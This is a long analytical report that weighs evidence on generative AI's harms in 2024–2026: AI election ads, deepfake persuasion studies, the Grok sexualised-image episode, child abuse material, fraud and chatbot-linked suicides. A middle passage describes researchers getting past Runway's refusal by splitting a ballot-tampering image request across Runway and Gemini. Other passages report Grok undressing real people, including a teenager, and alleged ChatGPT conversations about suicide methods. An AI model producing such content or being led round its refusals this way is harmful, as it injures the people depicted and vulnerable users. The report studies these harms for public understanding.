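AI may be making voters easier to persuade, though through conversation rather than fakes. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. The conversations shifted voters' preferences more than political advertisements usually do. But these voters had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

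### The 2026 midterms

Most of this evidence is about the tools available in 2024. By the November 2026 US midterms, the tools were much better, and campaigns had begun to use them openly in paid advertising.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track American campaign advertising, looked for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, ads that the press had reported as AI-made, and ads that its own coders recognised. Its running totals, which include broadcast television, streaming and online ads, rose quickly:

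| Count published | AI-made or AI-enhanced ads | Estimated spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | At least $137 million |

A week after the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a higher total, which was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 figure was tiny. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports it as $50,000.

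The project's totals are almost certainly too low, since no federal law requires advertisers to disclose their use of AI. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), 69% of the ads had no disclaimer. But the list includes any ad that AI "generated or enhanced", so many of the 220 may contain no deepfake. The sums are also small compared with other campaign advertising. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), the two parties' Senate candidates benefited from $463 million of advertising in two weeks that autumn. The AI ads that the project had found by then, across all races, cost less than a third of that.

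Nearly all of this money paid for showing the ads, as one would expect if distribution is the expensive part. Spending averaged about $620,000 for each of the 220 ads, far more than it costs to generate a video.

Many of the ads do not fit neatly into Kapoor and Narayanan's two categories. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, released a realistic ad in which an AI-generated version of the Democrat, James Talarico, recited some of Talarico's most controversial statements. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, explains that the statements came from real remarks, but that the ad changed some of the wording and removed some of the context. A voter who mistook the video for real footage could still get a roughly accurate idea of some of Talarico's opinions. Other ads were closer to cartoons. Xinhua describes one that showed Abdul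 El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Few viewers will have thought that this really happened, though some may have accepted the ad's message about him.

The typical synthetic video of 2026 was a paid advertisement that an American political group aired for weeks. In the September count, pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 83% of the spending and pro-Democratic sponsors for 14%. In 2019 the forecasters had instead imagined a foreign power releasing an anonymous fake on the eve of a vote.

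Republicans then lost badly, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), a report for the broadcaster NPR, gives its conclusion in its title. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

The result rules out the idea that AI ads reliably win elections, but it is poor evidence that they moved nobody. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and outside groups tend to spend most where their candidate is in trouble, so losing candidates could have a lot of AI advertising behind them even if every ad helped. The ads may also have hurt the candidates they supported. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton might have done better to let the quotations speak for themselves,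 because voters of both parties distrust AI. To find out whether using AI helps or hurts, a campaign would have to show an AI ad and a conventional one with the same message to randomly chosen voters.

Chatbots were a second worry in 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested them between February and August and repeated some of the tests in October. Its researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, using the profiles and posts of real election deniers. Ahmed, who worked on the study, says all six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made small factual mistakes.

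The results for images were much worse. Every tool the researchers tried produced a convincing fake, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box or a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots then failed to recognise the images as AI-made, even images they had generated themselves. Some refusals were easy to get round. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, to show somebody tampering with postal ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. They then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, which it did.

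By October, ChatGPT had improved and answered such requests with cartoons. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

Safeguards in 2026 were therefore too weak to explain the lack of a successful fake. Anyone could have made a convincing picture of ballot fraud in minutes. The tests don't show how many people wanted to, whether such a picture would have persuaded voters who did not already believe in the fraud, or whether other precautions helped.

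### Effects that an election result would not show

Fakes can influence people. In *Deepfaked Online Content Is Highly Effective in Manipulating People's Attitudes and Intentions* (2021), Sean Hughes and colleagues showed participants a video of a stranger saying either pleasant or unpleasant things about himself. Some saw genuine footage and others a deepfake. The deepfake changed their opinion of the man about as much as the real video did, and it also affected people who realised it was fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, similarly told Walker that viewers can recognise an ad as synthetic and still dislike the candidate more afterwards.

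People have no existing opinion of a stranger, however, which makes their view of him easier to change. For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Tom Dobber and colleagues showed Dutch participants a deepfake of a Christian Democrat leader joking about the crucifixion. It lowered their opinion of the politician but not of the party. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented thousands of Americans with an invented scandal about a politician. About as many believed it from a written headline or an audio clip as from a deepfake. Fakes can therefore deceive people and damage a reputation, but it is doubtful that AI video does either much better than a written lie.

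A real effect on votes could easily go undetected. Suppose an experiment shows a fake to half the participants, then asks all of them how they will vote in an evenly split race. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about 0.5 × (2.8 / *d*)² people in each half, or 39,200 for a shift of one percentage point.

Much smaller effects can decide an election. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about five million, so a fake that moved 0.12% of voters from one candidate to the other would have reversed the result. If every voter had seen the fake, an experiment would need more than five million participants to detect an effect that small. If only a fifth of voters had seen it, the effect on each viewer would have to be five times as large, and about 220,000 participants would be enough to detect it. Researchers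 can reduce these numbers by asking participants about their preferences beforehand, but hardly any study of deepfakes comes near them.

The same arithmetic also weakens any claim that a fake did decide a close election. An effect too small to detect can't be proven, and in a race that close, the weather or a late news story could also have made the difference.

Some of the feared damage does not depend on changing votes. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he worries less about AI fooling people than about the liar's dividend, which is the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake. Donald Trump tried to exploit it in August 2024, when he claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at an airport rally in Michigan. Thousands of people had attended the rally, and many had filmed it.

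The tactic seems to work better against written reports than against video. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement from the politician calling it false. The denial won back some support when the scandal was reported in writing, but did little when participants saw it on video. This result is better than Chesney and Citron had expected in 2018, though people may trust video less as they see more synthetic ads.

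A slow loss of trust is the hardest of these harms to test. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) found that a deepfake of Barack Obama left more British viewers uncertain than deceived, and that the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. Outside experiments, Americans' trust in politicians and institutions has been falling for years for many reasons, and nobody has isolated AI's contribution. Still, in a March 2026 Marist survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

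Warnings about deepfakes may be partly responsible for voters' distrust of genuine videos. For *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning made participants more likely to disbelieve genuine videos and did not make them better at telling real from fake.

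## Which harms did generative AI cause at scale?

Most lists of election fakes from 2024 contain dozens of items. Counts of sexual images made with generative AI run to thousands or millions, and the FBI links hundreds of millions of dollars in fraud losses to AI. These totals come from very different methods, and some of the best known are much less certain than the headlines suggest.

### Sexual images of adults before Grok

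Until late 2025, most figures on fake nudes of adults measured demand. When AI-generated pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024, one post drew about 47 million views before X removed it. That August, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Neither figure is a count of victims, because the 47 million views were all of images of one woman, and a visitor to a nudify site may make many images or none.

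Some of the activity takes place where few outsiders look. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a large measurement study of 4chan's Adult Requests board, describes some users asking for fake nudes of real people and others making them. The ten-country survey in which 2.2% of people reported AI-made intimate images of themselves is better evidence of how many people are affected, but it misses victims who never found out.

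### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network X that replies publicly to anyone who mentions it in a public thread. xAI let the account generate images in March 2025 and edit existing ones about a month later, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In May, seven months before the problem became a scandal, Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in photos on request and post the results publicly (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

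In July xAI introduced a new model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The company told the Canadian commissioner that it became aware of the sexual images on 28 December and began investigating. It blamed "adversarial users" who got round its safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "floss".

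Many users apparently did not need such tricks. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were among the common words in users' prompts. In one thread, a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request. Men replied asking Grok to show her in a bikini and in a sexually explicit pose, and Grok produced the images.

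On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the image editor rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On 8 January X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and about a week later it said that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing.

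These measures worked fairly well on X. In a follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's separate app and website could still produce far more explicit images, which outsiders can't count because they are private by default.

### What the three million images were

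The figure that most people quote comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help pick out the sexualised ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting counts, which CCDH scaled up to the full number of posts:

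- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images;
- 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children.

Each sampled image represents about 231 others. If the sample was random, sampling error in the first total should be no more than about 1%. The second total is based on only 101 images, so its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of CSAM. That is wrong because 23,000 is the middle of the range, not the minimum, and because some of the images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM.

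CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. It counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, as well as people in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH did not examine the prompts. A stranger's photograph altered to undress them, a bikini picture of a woman who does not exist and a joke picture like Musk's would each count as one image. The estimate of three million therefore covers all sexualised images, and the number made without consent must be smaller.

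Other estimates used different samples and definitions. Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* ran two AI models over 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They counted only sexualised images of women and meant their estimate to be conservative. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the surge. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, analysed a single day in early January for Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The detection company Copyleaks, whose estimate Indicator reports, tried to count only non-consensual images.

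| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 29 December to 8 January | 3.0 million, or 190 a minute |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million, or 140 a minute |
| Oh | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 24 hours in early January | 6,700 an hour, or 110 a minute |
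| Copyleaks | Non-consensual sexualised images | 31 December | About one a minute |
| Bouchaud | Images with people in minimal attire | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of the sample |

The first three results agree fairly well, given their different definitions. Copyleaks' rate is more than a hundred times lower. Copyleaks may have observed only part of the stream, and it did so on the day the surge began, but it was the only one of the five to consider consent in its count. At its rate of one image a minute, eleven days would produce about 16,000 images. The true number of non-consensual images is between that and three million, and nobody has narrowed the range.

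The figure is probably well above the bottom of that range. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post. These percentages cover every kind of request, including factual questions, but they fit the many reports of men altering pictures that women had posted of themselves.

The estimate for children is less secure, because two careful attempts to count sexualised images of them produced rates more than threefold apart. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of Bouchaud's images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them under five years old. That is 0.15% of the sample, against 0.5% in CCDH's. Applied to all 4.6 million images, Bouchaud's rate would give about 7,000 rather than 23,000. Bouchaud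 made no such extrapolation and warned against generalising from the sample, which also covers an earlier week.

Each of these totals is large by earlier standards. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. But a video that puts a woman's face into hardcore pornography is usually worse than a picture of her in a swimsuit, so comparing the counts exaggerates the difference in harm.

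### What regulators established

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations within weeks, and Indonesia blocked Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Official findings took longer. In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by using people's images for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The companies replied that their users, who type the prompts, were responsible for what Grok made.

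The commissioner also asked X and xAI for numbers. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing NCII or CSAM after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a figure for its app and website. The commissioner took no position on the total, so the official record has 126 confirmed posts for Canada and an estimate of three million worldwide. The Canadian count covers only posts that users reported and X accepted as NCII or CSAM, and the worldwide estimate includes images of people in swimwear.

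Britain's case is still open. In October Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content but had not yet issued provisional findings (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation is also unfinished. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law mentioned Grok.

The most serious accusations are in two lawsuits that Oregon and Virginia filed on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to win users and promoted a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) also alleges that the safeguards were weak. SpaceX, which now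 owns both companies, replied that those responsible had worked hard to get round its protections and that it had acted promptly to tighten them (Silverman, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 2026).

### Sexual abuse material of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it taken down, has the most careful counts. Its analysts check whether each item breaks UK law. They confirmed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. About two-thirds of the 2025 videos were in the most severe legal category.

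The 265-fold rise in one year partly reflects how few videos there were to begin with. Convincing AI video was hard to make in early 2024, but by the next year people could download capable models, such as Alibaba's Wan, and adapt them on their own computers. The IWF also sees only what the public reports or its analysts find. If analysts come across one large collection, the annual figure jumps. Material in private chats or on encrypted services may never reach them.

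The number of videos also differs from the number of victims, since one child may appear in hundreds of files. Some of this material shows children from existing recordings of real abuse, some uses innocent photographs of other children, and some depicts no real child.

In the IWF's first study of AI images, the count depended heavily on the test that analysts applied. In September 2023 the study found 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke the law. Quoting the first number as a count of illegal images would overstate the confirmed total almost sevenfold, although the analysts never assessed the other 9,000 or so.

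American figures are much larger and harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports from technology companies, logged 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data it had collected for training AI and found matches with known abuse images. Those were mostly old photographs of real children that might have been used to train a model, so they are poor evidence of what people were making with AI.

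Surveys come closer to counting the children affected. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. No hotline or police force has recorded anything near that number. Some of the difference must be abuse that children never reported. But surveys about rare experiences also include answers from people who misunderstood the question, and even a small error rate across millions of children produces many mistaken cases.

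### South Korea's schools

In August 2024, South Korean journalists and social media users exposed a network of Telegram chat rooms where members swapped sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and relatives. Many of the rooms were organised by school. Several different kinds of figures then circulated together.

The education ministry recorded 196 victims of sexual deepfakes among pupils and teachers from January to late August. After it urged schools to report cases, the total passed 800 within about a month. Most of that increase presumably came from people discovering or reporting earlier fakes. Police, who also count cases outside schools, recorded 1,202 sexual deepfake offences in 2024, up from 180 in 2023. They arrested 682 suspects, 548 of them teenagers.

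Unofficial numbers were larger but less reliable. A teachers' union received about 2,500 responses to an emergency survey in two days, and some 500 of them described people who had been affected. Volunteers mapped around 500 schools online using lists from social media, where a school might be named because of a rumour. The largest number in the press was about 220,000, the membership of one Telegram channel that offered a bot for making fake nudes. Members could be anywhere in the world and some may only have looked, so the figure is not a count of South Korean offenders or victims.

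The official counts are surely too low, because pupils can't report pictures they don't know about. But even without the 220,000 figure, they show that this was a national problem in schools.

### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. The center counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. PPC Land puts the totals for all internet crime at 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

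Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, out of $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A typical one uses a deepfake of a celebrity or politician to recommend a fake trading platform. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) criticised Meta for failing to assess this tactic properly. It found that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU, but did not state how many used AI.

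That leaves about $261 million in the FBI's figures for all other AI-related fraud, including calls in which scammers use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. AARP, the American association for older people, puts older adults' AI-related losses from all types of scam at $352 million.

It is hard to verify whether a scam call used a cloned voice. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told the US Senate in 2023 about a call in which she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and a man demanded a ransom of $1 million. Her daughter was safe. DeStefano was certain that she had heard the girl's own voice, but as far as is publicly known, nobody has analysed a recording of the call. Long before voice cloning, criminals phoned grandparents and pretended to be a grandchild in tears, and a bad line and the grandparent's panic were often enough to make the scam work.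 In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission received about 5,100 reports of telephone scams by people posing as friends or family, with losses of $11 million, but it did not record whether the voices were synthetic.

The $25 million fraud at Arup is a much clearer case, because the trick depended on showing several familiar faces at once, which would have been very difficult with actors. An employee in Hong Kong at first suspected that an email about a secret transaction was a scam. A video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues removed that suspicion, and the employee sent the money in 15 transfers.

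SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as a floor. That is right for the total people lost to frauds in which AI played any part, since many victims never complain and others don't notice the AI. But AI may have added less than that to fraud losses, because some of the victims would have lost their money to an ordinary phone call or a photoshopped advertisement. A complaint might also mention AI only because the scammer promised profits from an AI trading program.

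Separating these cases would require asking of each complaint whether the same deception would have worked without AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for election fakes. Nobody seems to have done this for fraud. A reasonable guess is that AI made a modest share of existing fraud cheaper or more convincing, and made possible a small number of frauds with very large losses.

### Chatbots

In the chatbot cases, the person harmed is the user and often nobody meant any harm, whereas the forecasts of 2018 and 2019 were mostly about one person using AI against another. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company that offers conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged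 him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him towards help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, some over suicides and others over delusions that the plaintiffs said long conversations had encouraged.

The lawsuits number in the dozens at most, but far more people are exposed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. This figure doesn't measure harm, because many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT and some may have received useful help. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use them.

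Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned in *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021) that people might treat a chatbot as human and trust it too much. But this risk was rarely near the top of anyone's list.

### What incident databases count

Databases that cover all AI harms offer an alternative to these many incompatible figures. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors have built from news reports since 2020. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs another that collects news stories automatically.

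Both count incidents, and an incident can be almost any size. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single entry covering about three million images, but one deepfake of one politician can also be an entry. Ranking harms by number of entries would treat the two as equal.

The entry's AI-written summary also introduces an error by describing all three million images as non-consensual, although CCDH never assessed consent. A researcher who relied on the database would repeat that mistake.

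News coverage introduces a larger bias, because journalists report what is new, what involves famous people and what somebody is willing to talk about. They cover a fake of a president on the day it appears but usually don't cover a fake of a schoolgirl, and often shouldn't, because an article could send more people looking for it. They also rarely cover the hundredth voice-clone scam in a city.

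*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Nahema Marchal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, classified about 200 cases of misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common goal was to influence public opinion, at 27%, ahead of profit-making and fraud. Sexual imagery is not a separate category in that ranking because the paper sorted cases by the perpetrator's goal. On this evidence alone, the people who prepared for political manipulation had chosen well, contrary to the usual account.

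### Why one ranking is impossible

We would need a common unit to put sexual images, abuse of children, fraud and chatbot deaths into one list, and we can't reliably convert even images, the simplest case, into a number of people. The 43,000 videos on Mr. Deepfakes showed 3,800 individuals, or about 11 videos per person. At the same ratio, Grok's three million images would show some 270,000 people. They would show up to three million if nobody appeared twice, and far fewer than 270,000 real people if most of the women were invented.

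Dollar losses are no better as a measure of harm. The FBI can total fraud victims' losses because fraudsters take money. A woman who gives up a job or leaves social media because of a fake nude also loses something of value, but she has no reason to report a dollar figure to the FBI. Ranking harms by recorded dollar losses puts sexual abuse near zero because hardly anyone has recorded its costs.

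Whether sexual imagery "dominated" the harms of generative AI depends on the measure. The claim is well supported if the measure is the number of fakes, because sexual images outnumber documented political ones by thousands to one even on cautious assumptions. Fraud is far ahead in reported dollar losses. Surveys suggest that sexual images have harmed a great many people, but surveys of sexual abuse can't fairly be compared with counts of fraud complaints, since most victims of either never complain. A single survey that asked the same people about both would do more to settle which has harmed more people than classifying another million images.

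## Did these harms fall mainly on women and private individuals?

Almost all the sexual deepfakes that researchers find on websites depict women. But in surveys of the public, men report experiencing AI image abuse at least as often as women do, and in the latest survey more than twice as often.

### What the audits count

Deeptrace counted videos in 2019, so a few actresses with hundreds of fakes each could dominate its figures. The same problem affects a 2023 estimate, cited by Stephan (2025) in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, that 99% of pornographic deepfake videos targeted women. A better method is to start with a list of men and women and check how many of each appear in pornographic deepfakes.

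*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), an audit for the German think tank Agora Digital, ran the names of 5,872 members of the EU's national parliaments through Google searches of 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covert photographs of women in public life. It found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The audit reports this as one in 14 women and one in 500 men, though its own counts imply about one in 440 men. After adjustment for age, seniority, politics, apparent migration background and national law, women's odds of appearing in the results were 33 times men's. Women who were ministers or party leaders appeared more than their junior colleagues.

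As a check, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Seven produced hits, each because a real pornographic performer had the same name. Women parliamentarians turned up at about the same rate, so the result depends on the coders having spotted such coincidences among the real names.

The words "associated with" cover a lot. In the follow-up audit, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), Agora Digital searched 200 sites for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and found 46 women and four men. It also published what the searches had turned up:

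| What the search turned up | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images, live on the site | 8 |
| A "gateway" page, with the MEP's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudify app | 22 |
| A live page under the MEP's name, source photographs, or a forum request for fakes | 11 |
| A search record that no longer leads to any content | 37 |
| A search record from a site that has been taken down, for example by police seizure | 26 |

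The rows add up to 104 because one MEP can appear in several. The first three rows total only 41 entries, so at least nine of the 50 MEPs appear solely in leftover search records. Some of those records may never have led to a fake, since spam sites use politicians' names to attract searches. A gateway page, which invites visitors to abuse someone, doesn't prove that any of them did.

The headline figure of one in six women MEPs therefore includes many women of whom the audit found no fake image. The audit found live fake images of eight women MEPs, or about one in 35.

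However, all eight were women. If sex made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries. In the national audit, eight of the nine men appeared only in search records that led to no content. Counting only content that people can find makes the totals much smaller, but it doesn't make the split between women and men any more even.

The choice of websites is a bigger weakness. Some were on the list because they carry covert photographs of women, so searching them will tend to find women. A different list would probably not reverse the ratio of 33 to one, but that figure applies only to politicians on those sites.

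Girls made up 76% of the children in abuse images where Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessors recorded the child's sex over the past two years, according to the IWF's *Violence Against Women & Girls*. But girls account for only 28% of the criminal material that children themselves report through Report Remove, a service for getting their own sexual images taken down. These figures cover real photographs as well as AI-made ones. A likely reason for the difference is sextortion, in which someone threatens to release intimate images unless the victim pays or complies. A boy threatened this way knows about the image and has an urgent reason to report it, whereas a girl may not know that hers is circulating.

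### What people say has happened to them

The 2.2% figure comes from a ten-country survey that Umbach, Henry and colleagues describe in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). The polling company YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in May and June 2023. Bengio and colleagues say that somebody had made fakes of 2.2% of people, but that figure also includes people who said somebody had shared a fake of them or threatened to. Only 1.2% said somebody had made one.

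The newer survey, led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne, covered more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% had experienced such abuse since turning 18. Both surveys break the results down by sex:

| Experience | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, 2023: somebody made a sexual deepfake video of them | 1.6% | 0.7% |
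| Ten countries, 2023: somebody threatened to share one | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Ten countries, 2023: somebody shared one | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Three countries, published 2026: any AI image abuse | 10.2% | 3.8% |

The difference in the third row is small enough to be chance. The other differences are not.

The second survey covered fewer countries and asked about more kinds of abuse, so the rise from 2.2% to 7% does not measure growth. The gap between men and women was wider in the 2026 survey, which included still images, than in the 2023 survey, which counted only videos. Leaving out still images therefore does not seem to explain why so few women reported abuse in 2023, even though nudify apps produce still images and 19 of the 20 apps in one study that Stephan cites specialised in undressing women.

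### Can both be right?

Part of the disagreement comes from counting images in one case and people in the other. Suppose 700 men each appear in one fake and 300 women each appear in 100. Women would then be 30% of the victims but appear in 98% of the images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Agora Digital audits counted people, and more than 90% of them were women.

Extortion explains some of the rest. A blackmailer's threat works only while the image stays private, so an audit of websites will miss it, but the victim knows about it. Men report more extortion than women. In Australia, 18.8% of men and 13.1% of women said they had experienced sextortion as adults (The New Daily, 2024), though those figures include real photographs. Interviews with perpetrators and victims are consistent with this. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on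 sexualised deepfake abuse* says that people often targeted women to harm, control or sexualise them, while those who targeted men wanted money, a joke or the man's humiliation.

Extortion alone would put men ahead only in the row about threats. In 2023 their lead was at least as large in the row about making a video, although some of them may have learned of the video through a threat. The gap is smaller for sharing, the experience closest to what an audit can detect, but women still don't lead there, even though the audits suggest they would.

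Women may also be less likely than men to know they have been targeted. Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who makes a fake for sexual gratification, or to practise, has no reason to tell the person in it, and that many fakes stay hidden in closed forums. If every male victim in the 2026 survey knew about the abuse, 63% of female victims would have to be unaware of it for the true rates to be equal, which is possible. But women in general cannot face 33 times men's risk, because 33 times 10.2% is well over 100%. The audits' ratio describes the people shown on pornographic websites and is weak evidence about the public as a whole.

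Survey error is harder to rule out. In 2023, men were also more likely than women to admit making sexual deepfakes and threatening to share them (1.5% against 0.6% for each). These men may also have been victims, since most people who admitted sextortion in the wider survey said they had been victims of it too. But the figures would look much the same if a few men had ticked "yes" to everything. If one man in 110 did this and passed YouGov's checks for bots and rushed answers, that would be enough to produce the 2023 gap between men and women in reports of having a video made of them. The 2026 gap would require about one man in 16, which is much less plausible.

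Older evidence suggests that the surveys are right that many men are victims. In *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'*, Henry, Powell and Flynn (2017) found Australian women and men equally likely to report image abuse, before AI was much involved. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) also found similar rates for the two sexes in the ten-country data when they counted every kind of image abuse, real or fake. Overall, 22.6% of respondents had experienced it. The finding that men and women experience image abuse at roughly equal rates is therefore fairly well supported. The finding that a large majority of AI abuse victims are men is less certain, because it comes from two surveys by overlapping teams, and Google was involved in both.

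In all these surveys, women reported worse effects than men. In 2017 women were more likely to fear for their safety, and in 2026 they again reported more fear and more damage to their mental and physical health. On the 2026 figures, women would bear half of the total harm only if abuse harmed the average female victim about 2.7 times as much as the average male victim. That may well be the case, but a survey that lists effects can't establish the ratio.

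Factors other than sex also matter. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) reports that 38.5% of LGBTQ+ respondents and 33% of people under 35 in the ten-country data had experienced some form of image abuse. For AI abuse, The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) reports higher rates among younger people, disabled people and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds.

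### From celebrities to classmates

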